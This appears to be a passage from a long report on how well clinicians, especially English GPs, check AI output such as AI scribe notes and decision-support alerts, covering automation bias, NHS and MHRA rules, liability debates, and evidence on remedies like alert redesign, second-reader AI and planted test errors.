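Radiologists more clearly tended to reject good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one common measure, but its help did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight.

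Reviews of many studies also suggest that adding a human to AI does not always improve performance. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reports that when AI alone outperformed humans, adding a human to check its work significantly reduced performance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. They found that clinicians working with AI did not always do better than AI alone in studies that tested both, and that the evidence was highly uncertain.

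Doctors can trust AI too much and too little at the same time, so these findings are compatible with the wrong-advice experiments. A GP who always moves halfway towards the AI's estimate will move too far when it is wrong and not far enough when it is right. Telling her to trust the AI less would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

A GP should have a specific reason for overriding a tool that has proved more accurate than doctors on patients like hers. If the tool diagnoses gout, a feeling that the patient's toe doesn't look like gout is a fairly weak reason, but a fever that she forgot to enter is a strong one, because it might mean an infected joint and the AI had no information about it. She still needs to form her own view of the case, or she may not realise that the fever matters.

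Requiring doctors to work out every case independently would be harder to justify. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the chest X-ray study, proposes letting AI read the cases where its confidence is high. Clinicians would read the rest and see the AI's suggestions only when they were unsure. This could prevent many harmful overrides, but clinicians would get less practice on straightforward cases, and they might need that practice when the software failed.

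### What simulated cases leave out

Most of these experiments used written cases, in which someone had already examined the patient and decided what was worth recording. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the preprint of Everett's trial, acknowledges that doctors normally have to gather this information themselves. A GP can see that the man with the swollen toe is shivering, or that he hesitates when she asks how much he drinks. If she doesn't enter these details, the AI answers without them. A tool that scores 87% on complete written cases may therefore do worse on what a hurried GP types in.

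Microsoft's study came closer to real practice because the physicians and the AI had to ask for information. But it used very hard cases from a medical journal, which are unlike most of a GP's work. A GP's patients often have minor problems that get better without treatment, and she can ask them to come back in a week if they don't. She would get no credit for sensibly deciding to wait on a test that scores a single final diagnosis.

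Real consultations are also harder than simulations in some ways. The doctors in Everett's trial spent more than ten minutes on each case, with no patient to talk to and no one in the waiting room. GPs under normal pressure might do worse than those doctors, so the artificial setting is no reason to assume they would outperform AI in practice. A better test would be to record the GP's and the AI's diagnoses separately in ordinary consultations, then follow the patients long enough to find out which diagnosis was right.

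## Checks by practices, suppliers and regulators

Before a GP signs an AI scribe's note, the supplier should have tested the software and her practice should have decided that it was safe to use. Once the software is in use, someone should monitor how it performs and collect reports of its errors. England has rules for each of these steps. Most of the rules assume that the GP reads the note properly, and none clearly requires anyone to check whether she does.

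### Vetting before purchase

Two clinical safety standards, published in 2018, are mandatory in the NHS in England. The supplier follows DCB0129, and the practice or hospital follows DCB0160. *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a May 2026 report from the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), explains the main documents. A hazard log lists what could go wrong, how it could harm a patient and what reduces the risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use.

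NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies these standards to AI scribes. A practice should appoint a clinical safety officer, complete the DCB0160 documents, ask for the supplier's safety case and train its staff. It should also make sure users approve every output before anyone acts on it.

Suppose a practice records in its hazard log that the scribe may leave a drug out of a note, and that the GP's review reduces this risk. If 40 in 1,000 drafts are flawed and she catches nine in ten of those, as the practice assumes, four flawed notes will reach patients' records. If she catches only a quarter, 30 will. The safety case would look the same either way. NHS England also lists automation bias among the risks that a practice must reduce, so a practice can rely on the GP's review in one entry of its hazard log and warn in another that she may not do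 it well.

A practice can choose its AI scribe from a national registry. NHS England published the first list, of 19 suppliers, in January 2026, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes*. By 8 October, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30. Suppliers certify themselves and submit evidence, including proof that their product has brought benefits in the NHS. NHS England checks only that each application is complete, does not endorse any supplier, and leaves all assurance to the local organisation.

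A practice may nevertheless take a product's place on the list as a sign that somebody has tested it. The military units Snook studied made similar assumptions about one another. Judging a safety case also takes expertise. HSSIB found that some hospital trusts lacked the resources and skills to assess prescribing software, and a GP practice is unlikely to be better equipped.

Vetting sometimes stops a product from being used. HSJ's *Trust halts launch of AI tool that lacked NHSE-required sign-off* reports that a hospital trust abandoned plans to try a major American supplier's scribe after concerns about whether it met NHS England's requirements.

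Some practices no longer choose their own AI tools. HTN, a health technology news site, reports that NHS Midlands has bought Heidi's scribe for all 1,239 GP practices and 15 trusts in its region. A regional team can examine a product more closely than a single practice can, but anything it misses could affect every practice at once, as the QRISK2 fault did.

### When a scribe counts as a medical device

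In the summer of 2025, the MHRA recommended that GPs use only AI tools registered as medical devices, according to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*. NHS England's original terms for the registry also required suppliers to hold Class I status, the lowest-risk class of medical device. On 29 July 2026, the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) clarified that many AI scribes are not medical devices.

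The answer depends on what the manufacturer intends the product to do, as shown by its instructions, labels and advertising. The MHRA gives nine examples, including these four.

| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Does exactly the same, but its maker claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Summarises a consultation and offers suggested diagnoses on request | Yes |
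| Saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

In all five of the MHRA's examples of scribes that are not medical devices, a clinician reviews the output. The MHRA does not specify how good that review must be. It considers warnings the weakest way to reduce a risk, and says manufacturers should first try to design the risk out. An on-screen reminder for the GP to check her note is such a warning.

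The Royal College of Physicians objected to the decision. It argued that an AI scribe doesn't just transcribe but also selects which information is important enough to include, and that this can influence a doctor's decisions. The college said that if a scribe that is not a device contributes to harm, responsibility will fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts.

Only devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body, so the change removes less independent testing than it might seem to. The bigger loss may be in monitoring after the sale. A device manufacturer must monitor its product in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA. The supplier of a plain scribe has no such duty under device law, although DCB0129 still applies to it.

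Derksen and colleagues reported professional advice to use a scribe only if it is a registered device, but the decision has made that advice out of date too. A GP who now finds that her scribe is unregistered can't tell from that alone whether its supplier has broken a rule or sells a product that needs no registration.

### Monitoring after rollout

NHS England tells organisations to audit clinical documents, review incident reports and collect their own performance data independently of the manufacturer. In a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA ask boards to consider automation bias and to make sure that contracts let them check performance when a supplier updates its AI model. The letter went to hospital trusts and regional bodies, but GP practices were not on the list of recipients.

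Some suppliers run audits too. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Satya Raghuvanshi of Accurx said that the company reviews a random sample of notes every month and feeds every issue back into the product, and that clinicians still review and sign off every note. Such an audit can show how accurate the scribe is, but it measures the clinician's review only if the auditor compares the draft, the signed note and a recording of the consultation.

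A single practice would struggle to measure reliably what share of AI errors its GPs catch. If 4% of draft notes are flawed, an auditor who reviews 500 will find about 20 flawed ones. If the GPs had corrected ten of those, the true share of errors they catch could plausibly be anywhere between 27% and 73%. That range is too wide to show whether their checking has got worse since last year.

A regional buyer could get a much better estimate. Five notes from each of the 1,239 Midlands practices would make about 6,200 notes, of which roughly 250 would be flawed at the same error rate. With that many, the buyer could estimate the share of flawed notes caught to within about six percentage points, and repeat the count a year later. Patients would have to accept their recordings being kept long enough for the count.

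The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, may ask whether a provider has deployed its technology safely, trained its staff and set up a way to report problems. But HSSIB found that no national arrangement oversees or enforces manufacturers' or healthcare providers' compliance with the two clinical safety standards. Its report covers hospital prescribing software, but the same standards apply to scribes.

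No study appears to have tested whether local evaluation declines once a scribe is in routine use. NHS England allows pilots to last up to four months, and practices may well check a product most closely during that time. Researchers could start testing this by counting how many practices update their DCB0160 documents after the first year.

### Errors that nobody reports

A GP who finds a fault in her AI scribe can report it to the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which began as a way to report side effects of medicines and now has a section for software and AI. She can also report it through her local incident system, which feeds a national NHS database called Learn from Patient Safety Events.

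In 2025 the MHRA told Pulse that it had searched the Yellow Card database and found no reports of adverse incidents involving AI scribes. Thousands of British GPs were probably using the tools by then, and later tests found errors in a substantial share of notes, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that they are safe. It may instead reflect gaps in reporting. In evidence to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up to advise on future rules, respondents complained of underreporting, inconsistent reports and low awareness of routes such as Yellow Card (HTN, 2026).

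The MHRA had asked GPs to report suspected inaccuracies as well as harm. One GP, commenting under Pulse's article, found this odd. He assumed that a scribe's note was a first draft, and he would not report himself for a mistake he had noticed when rereading his own first draft. Many GPs would probably agree, but then the errors they catch go unreported. They can't report the errors they miss, so most reports are of errors that somebody else notices later.

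That person is often the patient. Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, published *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* in July 2026. It began the research after people told local Healthwatch branches that scribes were putting errors in their records. YouGov polled 4,039 adults for the report in April, and another 44 people sent in their stories.

Several of those people had noticed errors that a health professional had missed. One, who was also a healthcare professional, spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary, and someone then described it as a typo. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives other examples from the watchdog. In one, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told of damage that the test had not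 found.

These stories show that such errors get past review, but not how often, because people who have had a bad experience are more likely to submit a story. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes' records are more or less accurate than clinicians' own notes.

Stanciuc reports that 27 scribes are in use across the health service in England and that none is regulated as a medical device. That number would fit a count of suppliers on the registry, which grew from 19 in January to 30 in October, but a listed supplier may have few users, and clinicians can use products that are not listed. Under the MHRA's guidance, however, a scribe that suggests diagnoses or treatments is still a medical device.

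The poll suggests that most patients are poorly placed to catch errors. Of the 2,795 people who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were unaware of any AI scribe, though in many cases there may not have been one. A patient who doesn't know that software wrote the note has less reason to look at it. NHS staff do not need opt-in consent to use a scribe, although NHS guidance says they should tell the patient at the start.

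HSSIB announced an investigation of AI scribes on 6 August 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS*. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are "not yet mature enough" to give confidence that anyone is identifying new risks. The investigation covers only hospitals, and HSSIB expects to publish in summer 2027.

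There is no evidence that clinicians report fewer faults as an AI scribe becomes familiar. The Yellow Card count started at zero, so it could hardly have fallen. If reports rise and later drop, researchers will need to compare them with the errors in a sample of notes, because better software would also reduce the number of reports.

### Who is liable

NHS England says liability for AI is "complex and largely uncharted", with few court cases to go on. It warns organisations that they may have a non-delegable duty of care. Under such a duty, a practice can't escape a patient's claim by saying it bought the software from someone else. The practice can still take legal action against the supplier, and NHS England advises settling in the contract who is responsible for what.

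The Pharmaceutical Journal reports, in an article on the same legal uncertainty, that the cost of a mistake will probably fall on the clinician or the employer for now. Medical Protection, a defence organisation that advises doctors facing complaints and claims, says in *AI scribe tools are missing essential non-verbal cues* that doctors are responsible for making sure a scribe's note is accurate and omits nothing potentially relevant. It also advises them to get and record informed consent, which is stricter than the NHS rule.

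GPs who must sign off AI-written notes have a demanding task, because omissions are so hard to notice. The requirement gives them a reason to read each note but no more time to do so. It also gives suppliers less reason to prevent the last few errors, because their customers take responsibility for any that remain.

Fortune (2025) reports that a different kind of AI tool produced false information about an NHS patient. The rules required a clinician to review the output before it entered the record, but the practice apparently did not deal with the errors first.

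### European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act describes what oversight involves in more detail than the English rules do. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the Act doesn't specify how much time those people need.

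These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk provisions to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The duties may not apply to a scribe that only writes notes, because medical software mostly counts as high-risk only if it is a device that needs outside certification.

American law exempts certain decision support software from medical device rules if a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in its guidance how it applies this test. A product that recommends a drug and shows the guideline and patient data behind its advice is more likely to be exempt than one that gives only a score.

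The American test is whether a doctor could review the tool's reasoning. She may not review it, or may review it badly, as some doctors did in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues. Neither this test nor the EU's rules set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

### The dispute over the clinician in the loop

Two articles in leading medical journals attacked this reliance on review in the spring of 2026. The first, *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the BMJ and begins with a specialist who sees a harmless cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound, which an AI tool flags as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the AI's view, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision and reassure the patient, and she risks being blamed if the AI is right.

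Accepting the wrong answer may therefore be the safer choice for the doctor, even if she is alert and confident. This is a different problem from automation bias, and telling her to pay more attention wouldn't solve it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and isn't a failsafe patients can rely on.

In *Who's really in the loop?*, published in the Lancet, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that oversight is symbolic, because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints reduce it to cursory approval. They add that AI can spread existing inequalities on a large scale, and that a single reviewer may not see harm that falls on particular groups. If an AI scribe makes more errors with a particular accent, for example, a GP who sees one patient with that accent a month may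 correct the note and think no more of it, whereas someone who audited a thousand notes would see the pattern.

The critics' word "symbolic" is too strong for some clinical review. Human review greatly reduced the errors in speech recognition notes, and clinicians rejected many AI drafts of their messages to patients. But those reviewers had advantages that a GP at the end of a long surgery may lack, and the critics are right that nobody knows how many errors that GP catches.

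Their claim about responsibility is better supported. On the day the MHRA confirmed that plain scribes are not devices, its joint letter with NHS England stated that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving the output. GPs already had that duty, but the suppliers of those scribes no longer faced the duties of a device manufacturer. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the ruling dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who said it relied on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they had no training to assess.

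There is still a good case for keeping the individual clinician's duty to check notes. The GP was in the room, so she and the patient are often the only people who know that a note is wrong. An auditor who finds the error a month later is too late to stop a prescription written on the day of the appointment. Two clinicians interviewed by The Pharmaceutical Journal accepted that reviewing and correcting notes was their responsibility. ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, argues that accountability can't be automated and that somebody must keep meaningful authority over decisions (2026). In Healthwatch's poll, 69% of respondents said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the note.

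Suppliers tend to agree, for reasons that may include self-interest. Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical safety officer at Heidi, says in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, not more regulation. Medical Protection wants training too, but also a clear framework.

Critics reply that a duty to check doesn't give clinicians the means to carry it out. Price, a legal scholar, argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) that a growing body of research shows that doctors are poorly prepared for this burden, and that giving them final responsibility poorly reflects how modern medicine works. A patient reassured by a promise to check the note may be trusting a check that takes 15 seconds.

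In *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen name four conditions for a clinician's judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene.

A GP with an AI scribe usually has the authority to correct a note and the chance to do so before she saves it. She often lacks the knowledge and time, because she doesn't know how often her scribe leaves things out and has only a few minutes between patients. The thyroid specialist may have plenty of knowledge, but she has less authority than she appears to if she has to defend every override. A GP using QRISK2 between 2009 and 2016 could reject a score, but that was of little use because she didn't know about the fault. Training would improve the first GP's knowledge, but it wouldn't give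 her more time and would do little to ease the specialist's fear of blame.

Whoever buys the software and sets the appointment times controls most of these conditions. Abulibdeh and colleagues therefore want to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI. This would give suppliers and employers a reason to measure how many errors get past review. But it could also give GPs less reason to read their notes, because they would no longer be liable for them.

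A shared duty would avoid some of that risk. The GP could remain responsible for reading the note, her employer for giving her time to do it, and the supplier for disclosing how often its drafts are wrong. The National Commission's September 2026 report emphasised shared responsibility, which HSSIB welcomed. But the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* summarises one of the report's main recommendations as continuous monitoring of AI-enabled medical devices. This will not cover a scribe that only writes notes unless the government extends it to other software.

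## What has been tried to keep clinicians checking

Clinicians may stop checking an AI tool because most of its warnings are pointless, a proper check takes too long, the AI's answer arrives before they have formed their own, or nobody tells them about the errors they miss. Each remedy addresses one of these problems, and the evidence is much stronger for some remedies than for others.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Where researchers have tested it |
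|---|---|---|
| Fewer, better-ranked alerts | Too many pointless warnings | Clinics and hospitals |
| AI as second reader | The AI's answer arrives first | Clinics |
| Links to sources | Checks take too long | Small studies with clinicians |
| Prompts to answer first | The AI's answer arrives first | Experiments |
| AI that withholds doubtful advice | Clinicians follow wrong answers | Experiments |
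| Training and warnings | Clinicians trust the tool too much | Mostly experiments |
| Planted errors | Missed errors stay hidden | Airports, and simulated cases in medicine |
| Random audit | Missed errors stay hidden | Clinics, but not for its effect on checking |

Most of the experiments took a single session, so they can't show whether a remedy still works once clinicians are used to it.

### Fewer and better-ranked alerts

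Until 2015, the prescribing software at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston sorted drug interactions into three tiers. It blocked the most dangerous combinations, required doctors to give a reason for prescribing the moderate ones, and showed the mildest as a line of text that did not interrupt them. The hospital then switched to a commercial record system in which all three tiers interrupted the doctor, who could dismiss every alert on the screen with one click. It later tried to recover some of the benefit of the old ranking.

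Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared the six months before and after the switch to the new system in the hospital's outpatient clinics. Interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance of the most serious alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%, but doctors had had no choice about accepting them before the switch. Acceptance of moderate alerts, a fairer comparison, fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. The new system warned about more trivial interactions, which explains part of the fall, but doctors also became less likely to accept warnings about the same pairs of drugs. For the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with warfarin, acceptance fell from 31.7% to 17.9%.

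Nine months after the switch, the hospital hid the mildest alerts, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Over the next six months, doctors' acceptance rose slightly, from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most serious alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for moderate ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that doctors who have stopped trusting a system may keep ignoring it after it improves. If so, a practice should remove pointless alerts before its GPs learn to dismiss all alerts.

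The timing of warnings may matter as much as their number. The old software warned doctors when they selected a drug, while the new software waited until they signed the order. The new system also marked severity only by colour, icon and label. GPs in the studies that Gani and colleagues reviewed asked for colour-coded warnings, but Brigham's doctors had them and still dismissed about nine in ten of the most severe warnings.

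A single well-designed alert can do better. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* reports a randomised trial of two alerts about beta-blockers, a type of heart drug. Clinicians immediately dismissed about 38% of the redesigned alerts and 71% of the commercial ones. They prescribed the drug after 15 of 106 redesigned alerts and none of the 59 commercial ones. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, a pop-up about sinusitis raised the share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment from 7% to 30%. Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge it. That study compared two periods, so other changes may have contributed to the rise.

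*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to those that did not. Making alerts quieter therefore requires someone to decide which ones should still interrupt, and a wrong decision could cause clinicians to miss an important warning.

A hospital can also pay people to pass on the warnings. In *Development and implementation of "Check of Medication Appropriateness" (CMA)*, physicians accepted 56% of the notes that pharmacists left in patients' files, and 83% when the pharmacist also phoned. A phone call is harder to dismiss than a pop-up, but it takes up both the pharmacist's and the physician's time.

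### AI as a second reader

A clinic can also reverse the roles and have AI check the clinician's plan, so she has to form her own view first.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tried this on a large scale. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Its first tool, AI Consult, gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that use rose from 4% to 47% of consultations over eight months in 2024. The paper recommends against relying on clinicians to ask for feedback, because overconfident ones don't.

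Penda therefore made the next version automatic. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. When the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, a language model reviews what she has written so far. A green tick means it found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice she can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up she has to acknowledge, though she can keep her plan.

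Penda had considered running the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. In tests, the clinician had often explained the plan by then and was uncomfortable about changing it. The British GPs in the Edinburgh films may have felt the same discomfort.

In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. The researchers tracked how many visits ended with an unresolved red alert. At first, 35–40% of visits to clinicians with the tool did, about the same share as for colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. So clinicians mostly ignored the alerts from the start, rather than heeding them and then losing interest, partly because the software was slow.

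By the end of the first month, Penda had made the software faster, and it then began an active campaign. In each clinic, clinicians who were good at using the tool coached their colleagues, and managers told each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. Unresolved red alerts fell to 20% of visits, but stayed at 40% in the other group. The share of visits in which the AI's first response was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some mistakes before the AI pointed them out.

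The campaign had no lasting effect on the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved. They improved at first but slipped back before the study ended. The study followed clinicians for only seven weeks after the campaign began and can't separate the effect of coaching from that of faster software.

Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. During the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and helped analyse it. The reviewers also saw only what clinicians wrote, and a clinician can turn a red alert green by writing a better note without changing the patient's care.

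In a later, larger test, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but either result could be due to chance.

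The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a modest benefit. Expert reviewers did rate the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians with the tool more highly. The language model cost about four US cents per patient, not including staff time for coaching.

The trial added no incentives to use the tool. A panel examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. These figures cover the whole trial, so Korom's study remains the only evidence of how clinicians' responses changed over time.

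Clinicians can also come to trust a second reader too much. In Korom's study, the physician reviewers found a treatment error in about a third of the visits where the AI's last response on treatment was green. That figure is rough, because reviewers often disagreed about what was an error. But a clinician who relaxes at a green tick is making the same mistake as one who assumes a prescription is safe because no warning appeared. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that long reliance on such a tool could erode clinicians' skills.

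### Links from a draft to its source

Links from an AI-written note to the visit transcript make each check quicker and easier. If a GP doubts the note's statement that her gout patient took ibuprofen this week, she can follow the link from that sentence and check the transcript in a few seconds.

Links to an AI tool's sources should help if they make checking easy enough. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link probably meets that condition if it leads to one line of a transcript, but not if it leads to a 40-page guideline.

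No study appears to have measured whether links help clinicians catch more of an AI scribe's errors. The nearest evidence comes from software that predicts a patient's risk and lets clinicians trace the prediction back to individual test results. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) gave this software to 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians in China. The clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence with the software, but they were about as accurate as without it. Senior clinicians explored the underlying data more and used it to challenge the AI's output, while junior clinicians used the tool more to organise their thinking.

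Greater confidence without greater accuracy is worrying, although 16 people are too few to draw a firm conclusion from. Links also can't show what was left out.

The form of an explanation matters too. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists did best when the AI set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made the radiologists more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

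### Prompts to answer first

A cognitive forcing function is a deliberate interruption that makes someone think before accepting an answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". The usual version for AI hides the tool's answer until the user has given their own.

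Zana Buçinca and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment on prompts meant to reduce overreliance on AI in 2021. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) lists three kinds of prompt from this research: making people decide before they see the AI's answer, slowing them down, and letting them choose whether to see the answer at all. Such prompts reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people tend to find software with stricter prompts less pleasant to use.

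The results in medicine are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which three such prompts failed to reduce bias among 373 participants judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent. The prompts did especially little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably among those who need them most. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis took longer and did no better than those who saw it first, though the researchers had planted no errors in it.

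*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a teaching exercise in which 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Their accuracy rose after they saw the AI's answers. But every student ranked the diagnoses alone first, so the exercise can't show whether answering first helped.

These prompts suit a diagnosis better than a note. A GP who had to write her own note before seeing the AI scribe's draft would have no use for the draft. The software could instead prompt her to enter the diagnosis and any medicines the patient mentioned, and then highlight differences from the draft. That would take perhaps 20 seconds and might catch the missing clarithromycin, which a link can't. This is only a suggestion, and a GP who saw the prompt 30 times a day might soon type the minimum needed to dismiss it.

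### AI that withholds doubtful advice

Software can also withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong. Designers call this selective prediction, and they have often assumed that clinicians who get no answer would decide as if they had no AI.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine American states. Each clinician read nine cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. Clinicians worked alone on the first three cases and had an AI's predictions for the other six. For half the clinicians, the software withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message saying it deferred to them.

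The table covers only the decisions on which the AI's prediction was wrong, plus a few correct predictions that the software also withheld.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's wrong prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong advice recovered some of the lost accuracy and stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments. But they still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong advice, and more than when they had no AI. They may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it didn't mean that. Or the predictions they could see may have distracted them from the withheld one.

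The result matters because an untreated pneumonia may do more harm than an unnecessary course of antibiotics. Real software would also perform worse, because the researchers knew the right diagnoses and could withhold every wrong prediction. A commercial product can only estimate which of its predictions are wrong.

Clinicians who had used decision support at work missed treatments 2 percentage points more often when the AI deferred, compared with 13 points for the others. The problem might fade with experience, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference was due to chance.

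### Training and warnings

Training and warnings cost little to introduce, and both are meant to prevent clinicians from trusting a tool too much. There is little evidence that they work. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours of AI training and still did worse with flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but not enough to prevent this. When the software failed, the students in Lyell's study usually missed the dangerous drug despite a warning to double-check.

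If every draft carries the same banner warning that AI can make mistakes, a GP can't use it to tell which notes contain errors. Penda's coaching was more specific. Clinicians discussed real cases in which a colleague had acted on an alert, and they learned how often they had left alerts unresolved themselves. This took much more work than adding a banner, but it is the only form of training described here that was accompanied by a measured change in clinicians' behaviour at work.

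### Why acceptance rates are not enough

A practice can't use the amount of AI text its GPs keep to tell whether they are reading their drafts, though it will probably look at this measure first because the software can count it automatically. If we count whole notes and assume, for simplicity, that GPs edit only to correct errors, the share of notes they change is p × d, where p is the share of drafts with an error and d is the share of errors they catch. The same result can therefore come from a few errors that are mostly caught or many that are mostly missed.

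| Drafts with an error | Errors caught | Notes left unchanged | Flawed notes signed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | 98% | 0 |
| 4% | Half | 98% | 20 |
| 20% | One in ten | 98% | 180 |

Alerts present the same difficulty. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that an unresolved red alert could mean that the clinician hadn't seen it, hadn't read it or had decided against it. Partial acceptance is also ambiguous. The panel in the Kenyan trial judged clinicians' responses unjustified for 716 of the 1,000 red alerts, but clinicians had ignored the advice entirely in only 232. So in at least 484 cases, a clinician had followed some of the advice and the panel still judged the response unjustified.

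*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends monitoring several measures, including response times, reasons for overrides and later harm to patients. These help, but a long response time doesn't prove that a clinician checked the output. A GP who leaves a draft note open for two minutes may be reading it or talking to the patient. Measuring how many errors she catches requires knowing which drafts contain errors.

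### Planted errors

Airports face this problem too, because weapons are so rare in real luggage that a screener could go for years without seeing one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that airports use to insert stored images of prohibited items into X-rays of passengers' bags. The software gives screeners something to find, regular feedback and a score. But some of the images look artificial, so a screener may learn to spot the fakes instead of real weapons.

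A GP could use the same method to learn how many errors she misses, which is the information she most lacks. If an AI scribe put a false detail into one in every 100 drafts, a GP who wrote 6,600 notes a year would face 66 planted errors. That would be enough to estimate the share she catches to within about 12 percentage points, and she would learn of each miss immediately.

Researchers have planted errors in simulated cases, but no health service appears to have done so in real patients' notes. The objection is that someone might act on the false information. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* describes a hypothetical case in which hackers add a false lung nodule to a patient's X-ray, leading to a needless biopsy with a 5% risk of a collapsed lung. An error planted as a test could do the same harm if the software failed to remove it.

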